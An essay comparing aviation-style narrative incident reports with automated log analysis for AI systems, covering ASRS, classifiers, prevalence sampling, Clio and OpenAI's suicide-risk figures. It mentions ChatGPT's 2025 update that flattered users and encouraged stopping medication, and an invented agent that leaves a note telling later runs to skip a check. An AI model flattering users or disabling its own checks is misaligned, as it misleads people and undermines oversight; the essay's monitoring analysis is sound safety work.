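# Individual Incident Reports and Automated Log Analysis for AI Systems With Billions of Interactions

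## How narrative reporting works, and what AI's volume does to it

Incident reporting is a safety practice in which people who see something go wrong, or nearly go wrong, describe it to an organisation that can learn from it. A narrative report is one such description, written voluntarily and in the person's own words. Pilots, hospital staff, firefighters and train crews all write them, and usually a small staff of experts reads them. AI systems strain that arrangement in two ways. They handle billions of exchanges a day, so even a tiny share of users could send more reports than the staff can read. Their developers also already hold automatic records of those exchanges, which software can search whether or not anyone complains.

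Many reporting schemes are modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA runs and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds. It was created in response to a crash on 1 December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport outside Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) six weeks earlier, when another airline's crew misread the same approach and narrowly cleared the mountain. The crew told their company and the company told its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. ASRS opened in April 1976 to provide one.

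A typical report is undramatic. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's newsletter, prints one from a private pilot flying alone up the California coast. The pilot radioed the approach controllers at least four times, got no answer, and dropped to 1,300 feet to pass under the outer ring of Monterey's controlled airspace. With no survival gear for a ditching at sea, the pilot then turned to stay near the shore and flew half a mile into the core of the controlled zone for about a minute. A radar track would show this incursion, and the pilot's account adds the unanswered calls and the reason for the turn. The pilot also complained that radio reception south of Carmel has been bad for years and suggested putting a relay on a ridge there.

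### From submission to database

The reporter fills in a form, almost always online, with tick boxes and short fields (aircraft type, phase of flight, weather, estimated miss distance) and a section for free text. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a slide deck by the system's director, labels the free-text section "Tell Us Your Story". NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a September 2025 filing about the system's paperwork burden, estimates that a report takes about half an hour to write. Most reporters never see NASA's own form, because airlines collect reports from their staff and forward them. The filing gives an upper range of 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which 107,100 come from airlines.

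Pilots have a personal incentive to report their mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report with NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the fine or licence suspension, provided the violation involved no crime or accident and the pilot has no FAA violation on record from the previous five years. NASA also withholds the pilot's name from the FAA. Few users of an AI product would gain anything comparable from spending half an hour writing a report.

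Two analysts then read each report and triage it by assigning a broad category and deciding how much more attention it should get. The time allowed for this differs between NASA documents. It is three days in Hooey's April 2021 slides, three to five days in the October 2021 *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021), and five working days in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to the end of 2023. The senior analysts are current or former pilots, controllers, dispatchers and mechanics, each with more than 30 years' experience according to the April slides. Their assistants are pilots and flight instructors.

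If a report points to a hazard that still exists, the analysts alert whoever can remove it. They send an urgent bulletin, or a "For Your Information" notice if the matter can wait. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but the recipients often do. Hooey's October slides describe a chart that gave an altitude as 2,000 feet instead of 3,000, which the publisher corrected after an alert. In another case, a pilot of an aircraft with winglets (upturned wingtips) fitted after manufacture reported that the wings had oscillated after light turbulence. That report prompted the FAA to search for similar incidents. It found about 40 and started a formal review.

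Alerts are rare. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alert messages, or one for every 278 reports.

After screening, the analysts merge reports of the same event. If two pilots and a controller each describe one close call, the database should hold a single record with all three accounts. The analysts also choose which reports deserve full treatment. They assign those reports codes from a fixed list of event types and causes, and they may telephone the reporter to clarify vague details and add the answers to the record.

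Analysts can telephone a reporter only until NASA removes the reporter's identity from the report. NASA sends back the strip of the form with the name and address, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing. The analysts go through the text by hand, case by case, because an unusual aircraft at a small airport may identify its pilot as surely as a name would. According to *The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of how well software classifies such records, placeholders replace tail numbers, operators and equipment identifiers. A later researcher who suspects a particular machine therefore cannot trace it from the record, and NASA destroys the originals.

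After a final check, the remaining text goes into a public database with the analyst's short synopsis. Nobody has confirmed that the events happened as described, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify reports. The agency passes them to people who can investigate.

### How much a small staff can read

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, about 300 a day. The number fell to 65,656 in the first year of the pandemic and was back up to 106,087 by 2023. The newsletter's latest monthly figure is 11,992 for June 2026, about 400 a day, although the figure for February 2026 was only 8,846.

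The number of people who read the reports is harder to establish. Wisconsin Watch (2011) reported a team of about ten part-time experts. Intake at the time was 50,902 reports a year, according to inewsource's *anonymous reports of close calls in the air and on the ground* (2011). NASA's briefing gives no headcount, but it puts the staff's combined aviation experience at over 600 years, which would mean about twenty people if a typical analyst has 30 years. NASA's 2025 filing puts the processing contract at about $3 million a year. Of that, $2.84 million is for labour, enough for nineteen full-time staff at an assumed $150,000 each. Both estimates are crude, but the true number is much more likely to be in the tens than in the hundreds.

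A staff of that size can look at every report but study only some of them. Wisconsin Watch reported in 2011 that 20 percent were processed in full. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body, estimated in 2012 that 13 percent of reports from 2008 to 2011 had reached the public database with their narratives. The FAA's undated *Business Rules* page gives a figure of less than 20 percent. None of these figures is current, and the share varies by subject. By October 2021, NASA was fully processing every report about drones or hazardous materials because the FAA had asked for special studies of them.

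Limited funding explains much of this. The system's director in 2011, Linda Connell, told Wisconsin Watch that funding had been flat since 1997, and the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended processing between 40 and 100 percent of reports. So aviation ran short of expert attention at about 140 reports a day. ASRS keeps up with only the first reading of its reports, though the usual comparison with AI assumes it keeps up with its whole intake.

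### Why counting reports is not counting harms

Logs, also called telemetry, are the records a system automatically makes of its inputs, outputs and actions. Airlines monitor logged flight data alongside their crews' reports. For an AI system, the basic unit is the interaction, which is one exchange or task between the system and its user. Published figures may count messages, whole conversations or agent runs (tasks in which the system takes a series of actions on its own). One conversation can contain dozens of messages, so a figure is hard to interpret without its unit. A transcript is the log of a single conversation or agent run.

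Unlike a collection of reports, logs show exposure, the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred. For example, ASRS received 39 percent fewer reports in the pandemic year of 2020 than in 2019, which Hooey attributes to fewer flights. Someone who saw only the reports might have concluded that flying had become much safer.

Two further quantities stand between the reports and the truth. Prevalence is the share of all interactions in which a given problem occurs, and the reporting rate is the share of real events that somebody reports. Together they give

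reports = exposure × prevalence × reporting rate

and a reporting system observes only the left-hand side. Suppose one interaction in 100 goes wrong and one user in 100 who meets the problem reports it. The result is one report per 10,000 interactions. A system that goes wrong once in 1,000 interactions, with users who report one case in ten, produces exactly the same number of reports while doing a tenth of the harm. ASRS intake rose 48 percent between 2001 and 2010, and from that figure alone nobody can say whether flying got riskier, traffic grew or filing became easier.

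ASRS was never meant to settle such questions. Charlie Billings, who helped develop it, held that incident reporting is useful for the insight that comes from studying the narratives carefully, not from counting adverse events. That defence is weaker when a system's staff cannot study the narratives carefully.

### The same arithmetic at AI's scale

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which draws on OpenAI's own data, reports that about 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or roughly 2.6 billion a day. The count covers only messages users sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans, so it leaves out business accounts and every other company's models, and it is now well over a year old. A billion interactions a day is therefore a modest round number for an example.

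If one interaction in 10,000 leads someone to send a report, a billion interactions a day would produce 100,000 reports a day, close to what ASRS received in all of 2019. After 23 days, the total would match what ASRS has received in fifty years. If reading a report takes ten minutes, which seems fair for a text that took perhaps half an hour to write, reading one day's reports would take a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours. That would require about 2,080 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Reading each report twice, as ASRS does, would require about 4,170 people, not counting the time needed for telephone calls, coding or removing names.

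The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which is a guess. The table changes only the share of interactions that produce a report and keeps the billion interactions and the ten minutes fixed.

| Interactions per report | Reports a day | People needed to read each once |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | about 2,080 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | about 208 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | about 21 |
| 10 million | 100 | about 2 |

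At one report per million interactions, a staff about the size that ASRS seems to have could handle the reports. Today's ASRS intake of 400 a day would correspond to one report per 2.5 million. Where a developer falls in this table depends partly on how it designs its reporting system. A button beside every answer would bring in many short complaints, while a long form that few people know about would bring in few reports. Under plausible assumptions, reports would overload the staff. A developer could avoid this by making reporting hard, but some incidents would then go unreported.

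The main obstacle is recognizing related reports when thousands of people share the reading. Cost is a smaller problem. ASRS spends about $24 per report received, and at that rate 36.5 million reports a year would cost around $870 million, a large sum for a public agency but conceivable for the largest AI companies. If ASRS has twenty analysts and two of them read each report, each analyst sees about a tenth of all reports and has a fair chance of remembering last month's report when a similar one arrives. With 2,080 readers, each would see 48 reports a day out of 100,000. Two accounts of the same odd failure would almost certainly go to different readers, so other people or software would have to make the connections that ASRS analysts now make from memory.

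Besides volume, a second difficulty is that people can report only the problems they notice. The Monterey pilot knew about the incursion within a minute, but a person who gets a subtly wrong answer from an AI system, or a slightly worse answer than a different user would have got, may never find out. Such harms could be very common without anyone reporting them.

People disagree about how much individual reports are worth when a developer can have software search the logs directly. Some think the reports are worth little, because classifiers, programs that label each transcript as showing a given problem or not, can cover every user without waiting for volunteers, even if they raise false alarms. Others would keep narrative reports for unusual cases, where the person involved noticed something nobody had thought to search for. Advocates of aggregated individual reporting would collect many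 people's reports about one system and analyse them together, which could reveal patterns that no single reporter could see. Others would have language models read the reports, and in some versions write them too, so that the number of human readers no longer limits how many reports can be read.

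## The case for relying on automated analysis of logs

If software can label transcripts accurately enough, a developer can estimate prevalence directly from its logs without knowing the reporting rate. Logs cover nearly every interaction, including those where the user was in no condition to file a report.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to measure how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users, or fail to discourage them. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news stories. It found two matching cases for 2024 and twelve entries for 2025. The researchers' method converted those twelve entries into between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nine of the twelve were individual cases or safety tests, so most of that total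 presumably comes from the other three, which described many people at once. One of those three relied on a statement OpenAI had made about its users. The jump from two to at least 10,014 is therefore little evidence that chatbots became more dangerous, because it depends so heavily on what organisations happened to publish.

Machine reading is also cheap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a log-analysis system at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and estimates that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, summarising and sorting a billion conversations a day would cost about $178 million a year, a fifth of the earlier estimate for having experts handle one report per 10,000 conversations. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because a retired airline captain learns more from a report than a small language model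 can extract from a transcript, but the software would cover 10,000 times as many cases.

### Running a classifier on all traffic

To build a classifier, a developer first writes a definition of the problem, with examples and borderline cases. People label a set of transcripts using that definition. Engineers then train a model on the labels, or give a language model the definition as instructions, and test it on labelled transcripts it has not seen. They measure its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless cases it does not flag). If both are good enough, the classifier runs on every message or conversation and gives each a score. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a response, such as blocking the answer or adding the conversation to a human reviewer's queue.

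Large developers use several of these programs in layers. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they pass, and slower classifiers that need more computing power re-examine whatever the filters flag. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the real-time classifiers may miss. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes how the company combines real-time classifiers for text, images and audio with human review.

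Automated analysis has its clearest advantage where nobody involved would file a report, as when people upload child sexual abuse material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of such material to the US clearinghouse for these cases. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, which would not be on any list of fingerprints.

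Enforcement on this scale also produces mistakes. In the same six months, users filed 398,000 appeals against bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. Not every ban starts with a classifier, but the company learned of these errors because the people affected wrote in, and a purely automated system would not have that kind of evidence.

Developers can sometimes check a classifier's labels against a more objective record. In a 2026 study of its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic compared a classifier's labels with telemetry. The telemetry showed that code had changed in more than 90 percent of the sessions the classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code. Few harms can be checked this way, because logs can record that a file changed but not that a piece of medical advice was bad.

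Automated analysis does not cover every interaction. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 outside contractors, because a setting that switched off blocking also switched off the recording of flagged traffic. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. Developers run such searches, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a very large one.

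A classifier that scores messages one at a time can also miss signs of risk, which OpenAI acknowledges can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Scoring whole conversations helps but takes more computation. Carrying a short safety summary forward from earlier exchanges also helps.

### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

A developer can estimate how common a problem is without examining all its traffic. It can draw a random sample, label each item carefully, and calculate the share that shows the problem. Clinicians might do the labelling, or the developer might use a stronger, slower model that would not be practical to run on all traffic.

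If *n* is the number of conversations in the sample and *p* is the share with the problem, the uncertainty that comes from the luck of the draw is

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

and the true share lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95 percent of the time. Suppose reviewers label 100,000 conversations and find the problem in 150. Then *p* is 0.0015, or 0.15 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 100,000, which is about 0.00012, or 0.012 percentage points. The 95 percent range runs from roughly 0.126 to 0.174 percent. For a system with a billion conversations a day, that means between 1.26 and 1.74 million affected conversations daily.

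The formula does not include the total volume of traffic. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 100,000 conversations give as precise an estimate for a billion conversations as for ten million. Labelling the sample is still a lot of work, about as much as reading a single day's reports in the earlier example. However, the developer might do it once a month instead of every day, and could have a model do most of the labelling while people check a portion.

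The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many real cases the sample contains. With 150 cases, the standard error is about 8 percent of the estimate. A problem that occurs once in a million conversations would most likely not appear in the sample.

The formula also assumes that the draws are independent and the labels correct, and neither assumption is safe. A sample of messages may include dozens from the same few heavy users, which makes the estimate less certain than the formula suggests. The estimate also depends on how the sample is drawn. Tamkin and colleagues used one procedure that picked conversations at random, so that long and short ones counted equally. In another, they picked Claude's replies at random and kept one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to be included. If people in distress tend to talk for longer, the second procedure would give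 a higher estimate of distress for the same traffic.

### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, contains the best-known prevalence estimates for a chatbot. It estimates that around 0.15 percent of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also gives estimates for signs of psychosis or mania and for unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people, using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users.

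| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person may show several signs. The message figure for suicide also has a wider definition than the user figure, because it includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

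To get these numbers, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad responses. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. The company then used its detection tools to estimate how often the signs occur in real traffic. It did not publish the sample size, the margin of error or the tools' error rates, so outsiders cannot calculate a standard error.

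OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the result, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It also said that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms. A hypothetical detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1 percent from false alarms alone, two thirds of the published estimate. A larger sample would not correct such labeling errors. It would reduce sampling error, but that is probably a smaller problem, since OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and can make its sample as large as it likes.

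Even if the true figure were a third of the estimate, it would be 400,000 people a week. No reporting scheme could have produced that number, because a person planning suicide is unlikely to describe the conversation to a safety team and may not think the chatbot has done anything wrong.

The 0.15 percent measures the condition of users, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and the chatbot may have done nothing wrong. Mengesha and colleagues would call a conversation in which someone seeks support about suicidal thoughts an exposure. Harm occurs when the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. OpenAI published a figure for exposure, but for inadequate responses it gave only a relative change, estimating that its safeguards and updated model had cut their rate in this area by 65 percent. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can calculate how many responses were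 inadequate. OpenAI also reported that its new model behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty and said that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Automated analysis of logs also lets a developer see, within days of changing a model, whether the rate of a known problem has fallen. A drop in voluntary reports might only mean that people had grown tired of reporting.

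Later publications have not refined the estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, raised the figure for weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new rate. If the old rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. Two months later, Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), an excerpt from the health news site STAT, still used the October 2025 percentages. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT that October, along with a report that the product's parental alerts had not worked, a failure that an estimate of how many users are in danger would not show.

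### Clustering without a list of problems

Clustering software groups similar conversations for an analyst to look through. Unlike classifiers and prevalence samples, it doesn't require a definition of the problem in advance. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early large-scale example. It processed samples of conversations in stages. One sample contained one million conversations from a single week in October 2024.

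It began by extracting attributes of each conversation, called facets. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the topic, a language model reads the conversation and writes a sentence about it. In one example from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, a user asked for a caption for a short video about why small businesses should use video marketing. The model summarised this as a request for a social media caption about digital marketing.

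Clio then converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The standard *k*-means algorithm sorted these lists into *k* groups. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses *k*, which may be many thousands.

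Next, a stronger model read a sample of the summaries in each group and wrote a title and description for the group. The caption request was in a group about creating engaging captions for social media. Clio placed these groups inside broader ones, so an analyst could start with a few dozen top-level categories and then look at the more specific groups within them. The captions group was in a top-level category about digital marketing.

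Clio filtered out private information at several stages. The model had instructions to leave private details out of both the summaries and the group descriptions. Clio discarded groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes a privacy attack on the system, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example cut-off. Finally, another model read the descriptions and removed any group that still contained private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

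For safety investigations, Anthropic switched off Clio's minimum group sizes and final audit, and a few authorised staff could trace a group back to individual accounts. In one such run, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, which the company banned. Users could not have reported the network because none of them could see more than one account's conversations.

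Tamkin and colleagues also used clustering to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each cluster with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The scores and flagging rates broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the researchers found that the classifiers had flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons as harmful and had often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, which they won't always be, but on 200 conversations they had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings.

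Clio's main validation test used 19,476 conversations in 15 languages that Claude had written to fit 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set, about topics such as drug manufacturing and dangerous home medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84 percent. People who checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations judged 96 percent of them accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some of the topics in long conversations that covered several. In a separate check of 5,904 assignments, about 3 percent of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there.

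These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, but they give little reason to expect that Clio would find a rare failure, because each category in the main test made up about 5% of the data on average.

### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic soon applied this kind of analysis to economics as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that in February 2025 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks AI adoption through anonymised data on how people use Claude. The article also noted that only AI providers could see directly what people were doing with their tools.

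Anthropic has since given some outside researchers limited use of Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, it let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the researchers write questions, Claude answers them for every conversation, and the researchers see only the resulting categories and their sizes. The Stanford group measured something far more ambitious than topics, and found that in over half of the conversations people were delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

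An outside audit found no breach of privacy, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the studies' output and could not, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

According to the same document, the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics, and nobody validated the system in that work for judging Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Each run also puts a conversation into only one cluster, although about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and to use clusters to understand what those categories contain.

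### Who decides what counts as a problem

Critics can object that log analysis finds only what its designers already regard as a problem, and this is true of classifiers. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. The logs may have contained relevant conversations for much of that time, but a company does not count such conversations until it has defined the problem.

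Defenders of automated analysis can reply that clustering doesn't require anyone to define a problem in advance, and the spam network supports this. No rule prohibited asking for keywords, and the software revealed the pattern by grouping similar requests. Anthropic also ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it did not expect to have foreseen every risk.

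However, someone still has to choose how the software groups conversations. Suppose a model gives thousands of people the wrong dose for a common drug. If the software groups conversations by topic, it would put these in a medication group alongside conversations with correct answers, and an analyst would see nothing unusual in the group's title. To find the error, the analyst would need to have the answers checked for accuracy by a model that can identify the correct dose.

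Anthropic warns that if a question requires a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one. The instructions for naming groups also favour clear descriptions of harm, so sensible legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct, unhedged answer "overconfidence". Anthropic suggests allowing the answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the conversations first. But a classifier requires defining the problem in advance, which clustering was supposed to avoid.

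Badly worded questions are hard to detect because the privacy rules that make this research acceptable also prevent outside researchers from reading the conversations behind a group. An ASRS analyst who is puzzled by a report, by contrast, can telephone the pilot. The researchers tested their wording on WildChat, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed all of one question's results from the Oxford study because it suspected the prompt was misphrased.

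Clustering also depends on patterns that recur. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. Removing the minimum group size, as Anthropic does for safety work, only partly helps, because the algorithm still has to assign unusual conversations to a group and tends to place them badly.

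So the reply to the objection works for common patterns that the analyst's chosen questions can reveal. It is much weaker when the fault lies in the quality of the model's answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount that OpenAI noticed because so many users complained online about the same thing, and reversed the update about a week later. Analysts might well have found the change sooner by clustering conversations on a question about flattery, but they would have had to think of that question first.

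## The case for keeping narrative reports for unusual cases

Somebody had to notice the flattery before any software could search OpenAI's logs for it. On one view, narrative reports are meant to bring such problems to light. A person describes something nobody had thought to look for, an expert works out why it happened, and engineers then fix it or search for more of it. If that is their purpose, receiving a huge number of reports is no reason to abandon them, because the experts need to read only the unusual ones closely.

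### Billings and the report that needed no second

Charles Billings, the physician who designed ASRS and first managed it, set out this view in a talk in the late 1990s to people who hoped to build a similar system for hospitals. "Counting incidents is a waste of time," he told them. He objected that the reporting rate is unknown and that sorting reports into categories to count them discards most of what they contain.

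His example was a report that arrived about two years after ASRS opened. A crew had taken off from Los Angeles for Vancouver in a Lockheed L-1011, a large airliner, and found that it tended to roll sharply to the left. The pilot had to hold full right aileron, the control that rolls an aircraft to the right, to stay in the air. Luckily the day was cold and the load was light. With the first officer's help, the pilot managed to fly around the airport and land without injuries. The flight engineer then discovered that two spoilers, panels that rise from the top of a wing to reduce its lift, were fully extended and had been since the aircraft left the ramp.

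The crew had no good way of knowing the spoilers' position. Neither spoiler had a position sensor, so the instruments did not show it, and the pilots could not see the panels from the cockpit. The first officer had walked round the aircraft before departure, but its hydraulic power was off. The control surfaces on that type of aircraft can rest in any position without power, so a raised panel would have been little evidence of a fault.

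Within 24 hours, ASRS staff had acted on this single report by telephoning the people who needed to know, without identifying the crew. Three similar reports came in later. An automatic search of flight data might have detected the pilot's struggle with the controls, but it could not have found the open spoilers, because no sensor recorded their position.

Billings did not think that reports alone would make hospitals safer. Accounts of mishaps with potassium chloride and the cancer drug vincristine had already shown that the hazards were real, and the medical profession had not acted on them. He also expected little from compulsory reporting. Colorado's hospitals had filed 17 reports in two years. In his experience, all reporting ends up voluntary, sometimes because a hospital finds fine print that excuses it from reporting.

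He wanted an independent body to run any such system, and he wanted its readers to have as much expertise as the people submitting reports. The expertise requirement is harder to meet for AI than for aviation. A retired airline captain can judge most reports from airline crews, but reports about a general-purpose chatbot could concern drug doses, tax law, a suicidal teenager or deleted files, and no single career prepares a reader for all of those.

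### Macrae and the filing cabinets

Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in 2016 that healthcare had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach, because hospitals built systems to collect reports without building teams to investigate them. He compared the result to the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets in which British Airways kept its past investigations in 1989. Most of those records were only of historical interest, and the airline would have needed a very large staff to search them for trends.

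Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents staff had reported to the national system for England and Wales. Macrae suggested recording common falls in another way and reserving the reporting system for serious, unusual or unexpected events. He noted that airline investigators worry about getting too many reports.

Billings and Macrae differ on how much a report should contain. Billings thinks a report's value lies in its detail. Macrae thinks that a bare fact, such as a patient receiving another patient's medicine, is enough to start an investigation, because asking for more discourages people from reporting and the early details are often wrong. Hospital forms tend to be short. *Incident reporting and patient safety* (Vincent, 2007) describes the typical local form as basic clinical details and a brief description of the incident.

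An AI developer has more reason than a hospital to agree with Macrae, because it usually already has the transcript, so a user could report an incident in two sentences and agree to a follow-up call. Someone would still have to make that call, because the transcript doesn't include everything that matters.

### What a person knows that a log may not

A good narrative covers what the person expected, why the output seemed believable, what they did next and what harm followed. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes how he once clipped the corner of some controlled airspace in California and reported it to ASRS. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguish "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he thought he had permission to enter. Like the Monterey pilot's report, his account includes details that a radar track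 would leave out, and it shows that the radio phrasing needs fixing.

Pilots' reports were similarly useful after air traffic systems began to detect automatically when an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude. Pilots then had a strong incentive to report each deviation so they could claim immunity. The reports were monotonous, but they explained how and why the deviations happened, and several airlines changed their procedures as a result.

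A chatbot's log is richer than a radar track because it contains the user's own words, but it usually ends when the user closes the window. In an invented case, a woman who looks after her father photographs his medication chart and asks a chatbot to turn it into a timetable. The chart lists methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, once a week, but the chatbot schedules it for every day.

She wrote in her report that she expected an exact copy of the chart, and that she trusted the timetable because the first few medicines she checked were right. She filled her father's pillbox from it, and he took two extra doses before a pharmacist questioned an early refill. He needed blood tests but recovered. The log contains a photograph, a tidy timetable and the word "thanks". A classifier designed to detect dissatisfied users would miss the error. A classifier that compared timetables with photographs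 could catch it, but only if someone had thought to build one.

### Choosing which reports to read closely

Neither Billings nor Macrae wrote a sorting rule for AI reports, but their arguments suggest one with four steps.

1. **Novelty.** The reader compares the report with a list of known problems and notes any match.
2. **Severity.** The reader judges the worst harm that could plausibly have followed, not just the harm that did. The L-1011 landed safely, after all.
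3. **Possible spread.** The reader considers whether other people could meet the same fault, if possible by repeating the request several times.
4. **Unknown cause.** The reader tries to explain the failure from what the developer already knows about the system.

Staff read a report closely if the worst plausible harm is serious and the problem is either new or unexplained. They read a milder case closely only if it is new, unexplained and likely to spread. Reports of known hazards with known causes go straight to whoever is fixing them. Staff file everything else and read a random one in a hundred of the filed reports to see what the rule is missing.

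The table applies this to the pillbox report and two more invented reports. In one, a bookkeeper finds that an AI agent reconciling invoices has left a note in a shared folder telling later runs to skip a check. In the other, a student complains that a chatbot praised a weak essay, which then got a poor mark.

| Report | New? | Worst plausible harm | Could it spread? | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
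| Pillbox | Yes | Death | Yes, to similar charts | Unknown | Close reading the same day |
| Invoices | Yes | Accounting errors | Yes, to other users of the agent | Unknown | Close reading |
| Essay | No | A poor mark | Yes, very widely | Known tendency to flatter | File |

The bookkeeper lost nothing, so sorting by severity alone would have put that report in the same group as the student's. It gets a close reading because an agent that tells its successors to skip checks might do the same in more important work.

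Suppose one report in 278 is selected for close reading, the rate at which ASRS reports have led to alerts. Out of 100,000 reports a day, that is about 360. At two hours each, including a call to the reporter, this work would take 90 people, while reading every report once would take 2,080. ASRS produces far fewer findings. In February 2026, NASA issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures.

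The argument that volume doesn't matter holds for close reading but not for screening, because someone has to apply the rule to all 100,000 reports before anyone knows which 360 to read. At ASRS, people do this screening. A large AI developer would need software for it, or a form that does some of the sorting. Macrae recommends specific reporting criteria, revised as new risks emerge, with a catch-all category for anything else.

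### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers have also decided that authorities should hear only about exceptional AI incidents, but they select those incidents almost entirely by severity. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

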